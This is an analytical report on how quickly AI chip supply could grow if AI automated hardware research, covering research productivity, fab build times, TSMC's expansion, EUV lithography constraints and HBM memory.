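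Compute also has several definitions. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance in 32-bit arithmetic, which understates the gains for AI because developers have moved to faster, less precise formats. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. Neither measure includes how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips.

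This matters most for running AI agents. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold within a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The inference figure is based on an index that includes memory and communication between chips. The average unit of compute therefore became 1.8 times as useful for agents. If a dollar also bought 30% more compute that year, it bought about 2.3 times as much agentic inference. The same chips would then have a learning rate of 32% when measured in units of inference, compared with 18% in units of compute.

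Profit margins distort the figures further. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. But Epoch counts Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes a large margin. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, measured price-performance would jump without any research.

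A learning rate of around 20% therefore fairly summarizes recent AI chips, but it combines the effects of factory experience, design research and pricing. Isolating the effect of research requires measuring how much research was done.

### How much research it took

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured the research behind Moore's law in its original sense, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up the research budgets of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, leaving out work unrelated to semiconductors as best they could. They then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

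The number of researchers working to increase chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept growing at a steady 35% a year. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014. Instead, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

Bloom and colleagues describe this with a formula that can be written as

growth rate of *D* = *c* × *S* / *D*^*h*,

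where *D* is density, *S* is research effort per year, *c* is a constant and *h* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *h* were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep density growing at the same rate forever. If *h* is positive, steady growth in density requires research effort to grow too, at *h* times the rate. The data give *h* = 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore requires about 15% more researchers than the one before (2^0.2 = 1.15). Over some 21 doublings, this compounds to roughly the 18-fold increase.

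*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from Forethought, emphasises a more optimistic estimate: compute per dollar has recently doubled about five times for every doubling of cumulative inputs to hardware research. This follows from the same formula, which, added up over time, makes density proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/*h*. With *h* at 0.2, that power is five. Research effort doubled about once a decade, and density doubled five times in the same decade.

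Whether ideas got "harder" to find depends on what one expects from a researcher. The commentary *Equitable Growth's Must-Read* notes that after 25 doublings chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. It finds it unsurprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many people, since that doubling adds far more density than an early one did. For a feedback loop, it is useful to compare the 15% increase in research that the next doubling requires with the increase that the last doubling makes possible. If AI did the research, twice the compute per dollar could support up to twice as many AI researchers for the same money, an increase far above the required 15%.

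### A disputed figure

The same factor of five has caused confusion about a table in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). The table lists how many times production has to double before cost halves. Most entries are between one and ten, but the entry for Moore's law is 0.2. One reader objected that the cost of chips is usually said to fall by 20–30% per doubling, so halving it would take two or three doublings.

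The objection is right about production. If cost halved after 0.2 doublings of output, a full doubling would cut it by 97%, and a year of 2.5-fold growth would cut it by 99%. Costs have not fallen nearly that fast. But according to a footnote to the table, "production" in the rows taken from Bloom and colleagues means cumulative spending on research. The 0.2 is the *h* of the formula above, under a misleading column heading. It also concerns transistor density, not cost.

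The two figures are compatible if output doubles ten to fifteen times for each doubling of research. AI compute, growing 2.5-fold a year, would double 13 times in a decade, which is about how long the research effort behind Moore's law took to double once. Davidson and Hadshar use 0.2 to estimate how quickly robots might get cheaper, and defend it by assuming that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots does. Chip research has grown far more slowly than chip output, so using 0.2 in an ordinary experience curve for chips would be a serious mistake.

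### How solid the factor of five is

The factor of five is the growth of density divided by the growth of research. This calculation attributes the entire improvement to research, including any part that came from production experience. A learning rate computed from steady growth has the same weakness.

The factor also depends on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues' narrowest measure of the industry's research grew 8-fold and their broadest 26-fold, which would put the factor at about 7 and 4.6 respectively. Counting Intel alone gives 2.6, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its later growth is a poor guide to the industry's.

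The estimate depends just as much on which output is measured. Intel's cost per transistor fell by 17% a year between 2002 and 2014. If research effort grew at its long-run rate of 6.8% a year, cost halved only about 2.7 times per doubling of research. The same calculation with a 30% annual gain in AI price-performance gives 3.9 doublings. Three to five doublings of compute per dollar for each doubling of research seems reasonable, provided that equipment, test wafers and researchers all increase together.

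AI would increase only the labour that goes into hardware research. Davidson and colleagues assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, so they lower the factor from five to three. They then double it to six, because developers can use better chips to train smarter models as well as to run more copies. They cut it to about four because ideas get harder to find, and cut it further to account for the limits of current technology. Any value above one means progress would accelerate once AI did all the work, because each round of improvement would provide more than enough research effort for the next. They put the chance of this at about 65% for chip technology alone. The doubling for smarter models is the least certain step, but without it the factor would still be three before the later reductions.

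### Work that AI can speed up and work that waits for the fab

A lot of chip research happens on computers. Engineers write the logic of a chip in code, check that it behaves correctly, decide where to place each block, and simulate heat and power use. Process engineers search measurements from thousands of wafers for the cause of a defect. More research labour could speed up all of this work, and software can score many of the results automatically.

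Companies have begun to use AI to improve chip designs. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs and tests them. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU, and Google's engineers adopted the change. Google didn't publish the size of the saving, and its ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage of the design process. The agent's measured gains were in software for existing chips. It made one important routine 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

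In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's models had greatly reduced the area of parts of a chip it was designing with Broadcom. He said human experts could have found the same improvements but might have needed another month. In both cases, AI sped up work that engineers could have done themselves. Saving time is still valuable when a design takes years. Both cases also predate the much stronger models of 2026.

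Manufacturing research is harder to speed up. A new process or material must be tested on real wafers, and a wafer takes months to pass through the hundreds of steps in an advanced fab. If a team needs four three-month test runs to fix a defect and spends a month analysing each one, instant analysis would cut the project from 16 months to 12. Reliability tests add more time, since engineers commonly run finished chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to see whether they fail early. AI is also harder to train for work that depends on physical experiments, as Forethought points out, because automated feedback on the results is harder to generate.

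*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the plant where they develop it, and that firms lose this knowledge when they transfer the process to another plant.

How much these delays matter depends on whether extra thinking can replace physical trials. The table below shows this for a sudden tenfold increase in research labour. It assumes that price-performance initially grows 32% a year and doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative research, so cumulative research grows by 5.6% in a normal year.

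| Assumption | Initial speed-up of research | Price-performance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| No extra labour | 1 | 1.3 times |
| Equipment and test wafers also increase tenfold | 10 | 9 times |
| Labour is 60% of inputs and can partly replace the rest | 10^0.6 = 4.0 | 2.7 times |
| The same, but researchers often duplicate each other's work | 10^0.45 = 2.8 | 2.1 times |
| Physical trials take a fixed 40% of project time | 1/(0.4 + 0.06) = 2.2 | 1.8 times |

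The allowance for duplication comes from Bloom and colleagues, who test an exponent of 3/4 on research effort and expect duplication to be worse when effort rises suddenly. In the last row, even unlimited labour could make research at most 2.5 times as fast, because the trials would still take as long as before. In the two rows above it, the speedup from adding labour has no such limit.

The last row is probably the most accurate for manufacturing processes, and the third row for chip design. AI could loosen the constraint by choosing better experiments, so that a new process needs fewer test runs, but it cannot move a wafer through the fab much faster without changing the fab. All of the results are somewhat too high because they attribute the whole 32% normal gain in price-performance to research.

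These estimates describe what researchers could have ready, and customers would be able to buy it only later. A finished design takes about half a year to reach data centres in working chips, and a new manufacturing process takes longer because chipmakers have to install it first. Nvidia could also keep part of the gain as profit. If buyers eventually received the full gain and their spending kept growing by 70% a year, the compute they bought would grow about 3-fold (1.7 × 1.8) to 4.6-fold (1.7 × 2.7) in the year the gain arrived, instead of 2.2-fold.

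### How much room is left

Chips cannot keep improving forever, because computation takes energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses operations per joule to measure how much further they could improve. It relies on an Epoch AI estimate that the current kind of chip could become about 200 times as efficient, or a little over two orders of magnitude.

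A more distant limit comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. One joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 OOMs.

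Landauer's limit applies only to operations that discard information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, and could in principle use less energy than the limit. Nobody has built a practical one for AI. Conventional chips are unlikely to reach the limit because they also use energy to move data and to switch reliably at high speed.

Neither limit applies directly to compute per dollar, because a chip could become cheaper to make without becoming more energy-efficient, and vice versa. But if compute per dollar and energy efficiency both improved by 32% a year, chips would use up the factor of 200 in about 19 years. If research started at four times its normal pace and ideas got harder to find at the historical rate, that would take eight or nine years.

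The full 6.5 OOMs amount to about 22 doublings, as many as transistor density went through between 1971 and 2014. Getting there would take 20 times as much research as the industry has done so far if each doubling of cumulative research produces five of these doublings, and nearly 150 times as much if it produces three. Most of that progress would also have to come from devices that no fab can yet mass-produce.

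Forecasts of when silicon transistors will stop improving deserve some scepticism. In 2016 Bill Holt, then head of manufacturing technology at Intel, expected the company to need a new kind of device within four or five years, and named tunnelling transistors and spintronics as candidates. Ten years later, the leading chipmakers are still improving silicon transistors.

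## How long it takes to add chip-making capacity

Better designs raise the performance of each chip, but making many more chips requires new fabs. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. At that pace, a fab ordered on the day AI took over chip research would reach full output three to five years later.

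That assumes the manufacturing process already works. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new process takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production, about two years longer.

### From empty land to finished wafers

A fab's site has to be free of vibration, which disturbs the machines. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) reports that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. In the United States, federal, state and local authorities review the plans before construction can start. State and local governments grant most of the environmental permits, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, by the think tank CSIS.

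Builders then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, a hall with almost dust-free air. A large fab can have 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, according to figures in Semiconductor Digest from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs. Building one that size can take 30 to 40 million hours of labour, or a year of full-time work for 15,000 to 20,000 people.

Workers install the tools once the cleanroom is ready. A fab of this size holds about 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections for utilities and process materials, or about 100,000 in total. One EUV machine arrives in 40 freight containers, on three cargo planes and 20 trucks.

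Next, engineers qualify the line by running test wafers until the tools reliably make working chips together. At TSMC's second fab in Arizona, for example, the building was complete by April 2026 and the company plans to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, which leaves at least 15 months for installation and qualification. If Wei's two to three years include this work, the shell and cleanroom take the other 9 to 21 months.

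Output is low at first because many chips have defects and not all the tools are in place. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered volume production at the end of 2025 but brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. This was a good start by industry standards. According to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), TSMC said yields were improving faster than they had for its 3-nanometre process.

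Even in a mature fab, a wafer takes about three months to finish. TSMC doesn't publish this cycle time, but it held 87 days' worth of inventory in mid-2026, much of which was presumably unfinished wafers.

### Build times across countries

VerWey compared about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days, or a little under two years, after construction started.

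| Region | Average days from start of construction to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| South-East Asia | 781 |

In the United States, fab build times rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new fabs per decade fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 fabs in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its build time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s.

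VerWey partly blames American permit rules for the slow pace. But this dataset measures time from the start of construction, so it excludes time spent getting permits beforehand. Most of the gap probably has other causes. One is that American builders don't work around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Another may be lack of practice, given how few fabs the country was building.

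Exyte's figures, which include permits and design, are 38 months in the United States and about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan. Subtracting VerWey's 918 days (30 months) from the American total leaves about eight months for permits and design, although the two sources cover different sets of fabs.

If American builders matched Japan's average, they would save about 11 months compared with the 2010s. That would take better organisation and more labour, but no new technology. Building in much less than 19 months would mean beating the average of every region in the data. VerWey's sample excludes expansions of existing sites, which can be faster.

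### Why TSMC could not simply add 3-nanometre wafers

By early 2026, demand for wafers made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process far exceeded supply. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) attributes the shortage to several AI chips moving to the process at once: Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. Apple and other companies were already using it for phone and laptop chips.

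TSMC couldn't add capacity just by ordering more tools because it had no cleanroom space for them. Cleanroom space has a lead time of two to three years, so the amount TSMC had in 2026 depended mainly on decisions from 2023 and 2024. The AI boom had already begun by then, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025. TSMC also had a practice of not expanding a process once it reached its planned capacity.

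Wei gave a reason for this caution in July, when he told analysts that customers' combined forecasts were inaccurate even though each customer was probably being truthful about its own needs. If several companies all plan to win the same market, a chipmaker that builds for all of them will end up with idle fabs. The time a chipmaker takes to become convinced that demand is real adds to the time it takes to build.

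In the meantime, TSMC increased wafer output by converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work and moving some processing steps to other fabs. It also decided to close two old fabs and reuse their space. Chiam and colleagues expected the 3-nanometre lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

The other source of wafers was phone makers. Moving a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 would have been enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were available. Chiam and colleagues expected AI's share of 3-nanometre output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That shift would increase AI's supply by a factor of 1.4 even if total output stayed the same, but taking the remaining 14% would add only another factor of 1.16. Some of the recent growth in the number of AI chips probably came from this kind of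 reallocation, which AI chip designers can't repeat once they have most of the wafers.

TSMC publishes each process's share of revenue but not its monthly wafer output. The SemiAnalysis figures allow a rough estimate for 2026. Phones account for 437,000 3-nanometre wafers, and phones and ordinary processors together account for about 40% of the total, so total 3-nanometre output is at least 1.1 million wafers, or about 90,000 a month. TSMC has said that annual capacity for its 2-nanometre family will more than double in 2027.

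### TSMC's expansion as of October 2026

On the October 2026 earnings call, Wei described the current expansion as unprecedented. *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of the call by 张, gives nearly 25 projects under way in its summary but nearly 20 fabs in its transcript. The figure of nearly 20 fits Wei's breakdown of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad. The figure of nearly 25 matches the 25 chip and packaging plants that Cliff Hou, a TSMC executive, mentioned a month earlier, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026).

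Hou compared the 25 plants with the usual five or six a year and said TSMC was expanding five times as fast as normal. This overstates the acceleration if 25 is the total now under construction. If each plant takes two and a half years to build, TSMC would complete about ten a year, roughly twice the usual number. In April, TSMC had spoken of doubling the pace of its advanced-node expansion.

The plans for 3-nanometre fabs changed only a little between April and October:

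| Fab | Start of volume production, April plan | Start of volume production, October plan |
|---|---|---|
| New fab in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 | First half of 2027 |
| Further fab in Tainan | Not yet announced | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Arizona | Second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Second fab in Japan | 2028 | 2028 |

In Arizona, TSMC had a finished building, plenty of money and customers desperate for wafers, yet it brought production forward by a few months at most. The further fab in Tainan looks much faster, with production due 15 to 20 months after the announcement, but it belongs to an existing cluster of fabs, and TSMC may have started work before telling investors. Announcement dates are therefore a poor guide to construction time.

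TSMC has promised another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more plants. The company gave no firm schedule for them.

### How delay limits growth

Suppose that existing fabs pay for new ones. Each unit of capacity, *K*, funds *b* new units a year, and these arrive τ years after the order. The capacity added today then depends on how much capacity there was τ years ago:

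d*K*/d*t* = *b* × *K*(*t* − τ).

If capacity grows at a steady rate *g*, then *K* = *K*₀ × e^(*gt*). Substituting this on both sides gives

*g* × *K*₀ × e^(*gt*) = *b* × *K*₀ × e^(*g*(*t* − τ)),

and dividing by *K*₀ × e^(*gt*) leaves

*g* = *b* × e^(−*g*τ).

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the capacity of τ years ago smaller relative to today's. One can solve the equation by trial. With τ = 2.5 and *b* = 1, *g* is 0.383, since e^(−0.383 × 2.5) = 0.383. Capacity then grows by a factor of e^0.383, or about 1.5, a year. With ten times as much investment per unit of capacity (*b* = 10), *g* is 0.944 and capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. Without any delay, the same increase in *b* would raise annual growth from 2.7-fold to 22,000-fold.

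| New units funded per unit of capacity per year (*b*) | Annual growth with a delay of 2.5 years | Annual growth with a delay of 1.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 4.5 times |
| 100 | 5.2 times | 17 times |

Halving the delay in adding capacity makes little difference when investment is modest, but the delay becomes the main limit on growth when investment is abundant. Automated research could lead to that situation by making fabs so profitable that money is no longer the main constraint.

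AI compute has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. To sustain that rate through new fabs alone, without better chips or wafers taken from other products, each unit of chip-making capacity would have to fund about nine new units a year. To match just the 1.6-fold annual growth in the number of chips, each unit would have to fund 1.5 new units a year.

These are long-run rates, and growth would approach them unevenly. If *b* jumped from 1 to 10 overnight, capacity would grow no faster than before for two and a half years, because only fabs already on order would open. Growth would then speed up abruptly as the fabs ordered after the jump began to open. Five years after the jump, capacity would be 45 times its starting level, compared with 7 times if *b* had stayed at 1. The same model can therefore give very different forecasts for the first two years after automation and for the first five.

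Some of the model's simplifications make growth look too fast. It holds *b* constant, although a large increase in chip supply would lower prices and leave less profit to invest. It also assumes that suppliers can deliver any number of EUV machines and other tools, and that a new fab reaches full output in a day. Other omissions make growth look too slow. Companies can borrow and start building before they have the revenue, and they can keep empty cleanrooms ready so that later orders take less time. Both steps would help most if companies took them before AI research sped up.

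### Which stages AI could shorten

There is little direct evidence on how much AI could speed up fab construction, so the table below is based on what each stage involves.

| Stage | Approximate time | Work AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 8 months in the US | Drawings, applications, environmental studies | Official decisions, public consultation |
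| Shell and cleanroom | 9 to 21 months | Schedules, orders for parts, checks that prevent rework | Pouring concrete, laying pipes and cables |
| Tool installation and qualification | 15 months or more | Delivery plans, finding the cause of faults | Making and moving tools, connecting them, running test wafers |
| Yield ramp | 1 to 2 years | Analysing defects, choosing what to change | Running wafers to check each change |
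| Processing a wafer | 3 months | Cutting the time wafers wait between tools | The processing steps themselves |

More research labour would probably help most during the yield ramp. But engineers still have to try each fix on real wafers. The full effect of a fix to an early step takes about three months to show up in finished chips, so an 18-month ramp has room for only six such cycles in a row. AI could test many changes in parallel on different wafers and often judge a change from measurements partway through, so fewer full cycles might be enough.

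If AI eliminated the eight months for permits and design in the United States and halved an 18-month ramp, the time from first plans to full output would fall by 30%, from 56 months to 39. With a *b* of 10, growth would rise from about 1.8-fold to 2.2-fold a year. The assumption about permits is probably optimistic, since an official or a court can take as long as before to decide on even a perfectly written application. Taiwan has less to gain because it already builds faster.

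Cutting the remaining time substantially would require new physical methods, such as assembling large sections of a fab off-site or having robots do much of the construction.

### Terafab, a newcomer in a hurry

Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are testing how fast an outsider can build a fab. Their Texas project, Terafab, has an initial budget of $16.8 billion, and Musk says it will be the largest building in the world, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). The companies plan to build 100 million square feet of manufacturing space, Tom's Hardware reported in August in *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. That is more than 200 times the cleanroom area of Exyte's large fab, although much of the space could serve other purposes.

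In late September 2026, builders at the Terafab site had poured some concrete foundations and were still clearing land, according to *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026). A few weeks later, *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) gave a 2027 target for test chips, a 2028 timeline for the project and a vision of expanding it to $119 billion.

If Terafab matched VerWey's averages, counting from September 2026, it would begin production in spring 2028 at Japan's pace, in autumn 2028 at that of the Americas, and in early 2029 at the American pace of the 2010s. Starting production in 2028 would therefore be ambitious but not unheard of. By Wei's estimate, the ramp would take another one to two years, so high-volume output before 2029 would be exceptional. Test chips in 2027 would be weaker evidence of speed, because a small cleanroom with a few hundred tools might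 be enough to make them, and the site is to include a laboratory as well as a factory (Frank, 2026, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*).

A newcomer also needs a manufacturing process and engineers who know how to run it, and these may be harder to get than the building. This is why Wei has repeatedly said that there are "no shortcuts". Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from making their own chips. But in October, Wei said that TSMC was discussing with Terafab whether TSMC could use some of the project's capacity, and that TSMC would have to operate any fab involved. If they reach a deal, Terafab could get a proven process and experienced staff, and might well start sooner. Its progress would then be much weaker evidence of how quickly a newcomer can learn to make advanced chips.

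## Lithography machines, memory and packaging: where few suppliers limit output

A fab needs lithography machines to print circuits on its wafers, and the processors it makes are of little use without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. A handful of firms supply all three. Even if automated research produced a better chip within months, these suppliers would still determine how many anyone could make.

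### The scarcest input sets output

An AI chip needs its inputs in nearly fixed proportions, so the scarcest one determines how many chips manufacturers can finish.

Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, gave the proportions for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Patel founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and measures output by the electric power that the finished servers draw. One gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. With *W*₃, *W*₅ and *W*ₘ wafers of each kind available in a year, the number of gigawatts is at most

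*G* = min(*W*₃/55,000, *W*₅/6,000, *W*ₘ/170,000).

If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 2026 supply of 3-nanometre wafers, they could free about 109,000 wafers. That would be enough for two gigawatts of Rubin chips, but only if memory makers supplied another 340,000 wafers.

The scarcest input has changed several times since the AI boom began. Packaging was scarcest at first, and later data centres ran short of power. Epoch AI identified packaging and HBM as the limits on AI chip production in 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that 3-nanometre logic wafers and memory had become the main constraints.

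These findings are compatible. As long as phones and laptops used most of the advanced wafers, AI chip designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers, and the shortage was in packaging, which had to grow almost from nothing. But packaging is much simpler than making chips, so it expanded faster. Nvidia has also sent some packaging work to Amkor, a packaging firm, and Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's packaging for some of their chips. Meanwhile, AI's share of 3-nanometre output rose above half, which left fewer wafers to take from other customers.

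The packaging shortage has eased partly because wafers are short. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make. If wafer supply suddenly jumped, packaging could limit output again, although TSMC is still adding packaging capacity. 张 (2026), in *阿斯麦Q2业绩全面超预期，再度上调全年指引*, cites a Reuters report that TSMC plans two more packaging plants in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan.

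The shortage tends to move to whatever takes longest to expand. Patel expects cleanroom space to be the limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines from 2028 or 2029.

### From EUV machines to gigawatts

Patel starts with the number of times a wafer passes through an EUV machine. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which about 20 need EUV, so the 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt take 1.1 million passes. The memory and 5-nanometre wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies that these additional wafers average five passes each.

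An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Two million passes would keep 3.4 machines busy for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Together they cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre full of chips costs about $50 billion. The machines last for many years and could make the chips for another gigawatt each year.

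At the start of 2026, chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700 by the end of the decade. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of yearly output, 700 machines could produce 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week, about a quarter of that output.

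Patel puts current additions at 20 to 30 gigawatts a year, so 200 would be a seven- to tenfold increase. Little of it would come from new machines. Adding 70 machines to the midpoint of Patel's range gives about 345 at the end of 2026, and reaching 700 four years later requires annual growth of only

(700/345)^(1/4) − 1 = 19%.

This growth is slow because output depends on all the machines chipmakers have installed, and a year's production adds only a fraction to that total.

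The rest of the increase would have to come from machines now used for other purposes. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, AI occupies 70 to 105 of them in 2026, or 20% to 30% of the total. Raising AI's share to 100% would multiply its output by three to five, but this can happen only once. After that, if each gigawatt still took 3.5 machines and delivered 32% more compute every year, the compute added annually would grow 1.6-fold a year (1.19 × 1.32), compared with 2.5-fold recently.

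### How far off the estimate could be

The number of gigawatts is proportional to how fast the machines work. At 150 wafers an hour, twice Patel's figure, a gigawatt would need only 1.7 machines. Patel deliberately leaves out future gains in speed, although ASML has made its machines much faster and is working to double the power of the light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If the average machine got 5% faster every year, 700 machines in 2030 would do the work of about 850 of today's machines, enough for 243 gigawatts. Total EUV capacity would then grow 25% a year instead of 19%.

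Changes in chip manufacturing could cancel out part of this gain. ASML's executives said in July that memory makers are switching more layers to EUV because one EUV exposure can replace several on older machines (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026, a transcript of an investor call). More EUV layers per wafer mean more EUV machines per gigawatt. Memory makers hope eventually to stack memory cells in many layers, a design called 3D DRAM, which would produce far more bits per EUV pass. Patel expects 3D DRAM around the end of the decade and notes that fabs would need extensive refitting.

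By the same arithmetic, EUV machines were probably not the main limit in 2026. TSMC's entire 3-nanometre output that year, roughly 1.1 million wafers, would take 22 million passes. Only 37 machines, about a tenth of the world's total, could do that work. Extra machines would not increase output as long as TSMC has no cleanroom space for more 3-nanometre production.

### Why ASML cannot quickly build more

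An EUV machine makes its light by hitting tiny droplets of tin with a laser three times in quick succession. Lenses would absorb this light, so mirrors guide it to the wafer. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors by coating a precisely curved surface with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in any layer can ruin the mirror. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine, so the roughly 65 machines ASML plans to make in 2026 need nearly 1,200, which is too few for mass-production methods.

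One stage inside the machine carries the wafer and another carries the mask, a stencil of the chip's pattern. The stages accelerate in opposite directions at around nine times the force of gravity, yet successive layers must line up to within about three nanometres. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart for shipping, then rebuilds and retests it at the customer's fab, which takes many months.

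More money would not solve this quickly. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do the work, all highly specialised, and estimates that there are over ten thousand direct and indirect suppliers. Each supplier of a critical part would have to expand before ASML could. But Patel says ASML and Zeiss had not tried to expand massively because they did not expect annual demand anywhere near 200 gigawatts, so their slow past growth is only a rough guide to what they could achieve if they tried.

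Automated research could probably help sooner by making existing machines faster. A 10% gain in speed across 340 machines would add as much capacity as 34 new ones, or half a year of ASML's production. ASML (2026) said in a video interview about its July results that many upgrades are now mainly software and take up little machine time. The company expected its service and upgrade business to grow by more than 30% in 2026. How much output a fab gains from an upgrade also depends on whether its other tools can keep up with the faster machine.

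### ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028

In April 2026, ASML planned to produce at least 60 EUV machines that year, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) raised this target to around 65, planned to add 30% in 2027 and said it was looking into another 30% for 2028.

In September, Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reported that the company was exploring ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028. It attributed the figure to JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen. The number 110 follows from ASML's own July statement:

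65 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 110.

In October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, confirmed earlier news that the company might go beyond the additional 30% for 2028. He said that ASML was seeking more and that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). These figures are all for ASML's standard "low-NA" EUV machines. A newer "high-NA" type prints finer patterns, but ASML sold only one in the second quarter of 2026.

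The table applies Patel's ratio to several possible paths. The last three rows start from 340 machines at the end of 2026 and assume that ASML makes 85 in 2027.

| ASML's production | Machines at end of 2030 | Annual growth from end of 2026 | Gigawatts a year if all served AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast of March 2026 | 700 | 19% | 200 |
| 110 in 2028, then constant | 755 | 22% | 215 |
| 110 in 2028, then 30% more each year | 860 | 26% | 245 |
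| 220 a year from 2028 | 1,085 | 34% | 310 |

Even if ASML doubled its 2028 target and kept production at that level, the number of machines would grow by only about a third each year. The number of AI chips sold has been growing by about 60% a year. To match that growth in 2028 through new machines alone, ASML would have to make about 255, more than twice as many as it was considering in July.

### Memory

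HBM is made of DRAM, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that it takes up about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. They estimate that the ratio could approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Newer AI chips also need more HBM. Nvidia increased the amount on each chip by 50% from Blackwell to Rubin and plans to raise it about fourfold with Rubin Ultra. Demand for HBM would therefore grow quickly even if the number of AI chips stayed the same.

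HBM is worth the extra area because of its speed. A chip can connect to memory only along its edges. According to Patel, a stack of HBM4 takes up 11 to 13 millimetres of edge and delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory along the same stretch would deliver 0.06 to 0.13 terabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less, and the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

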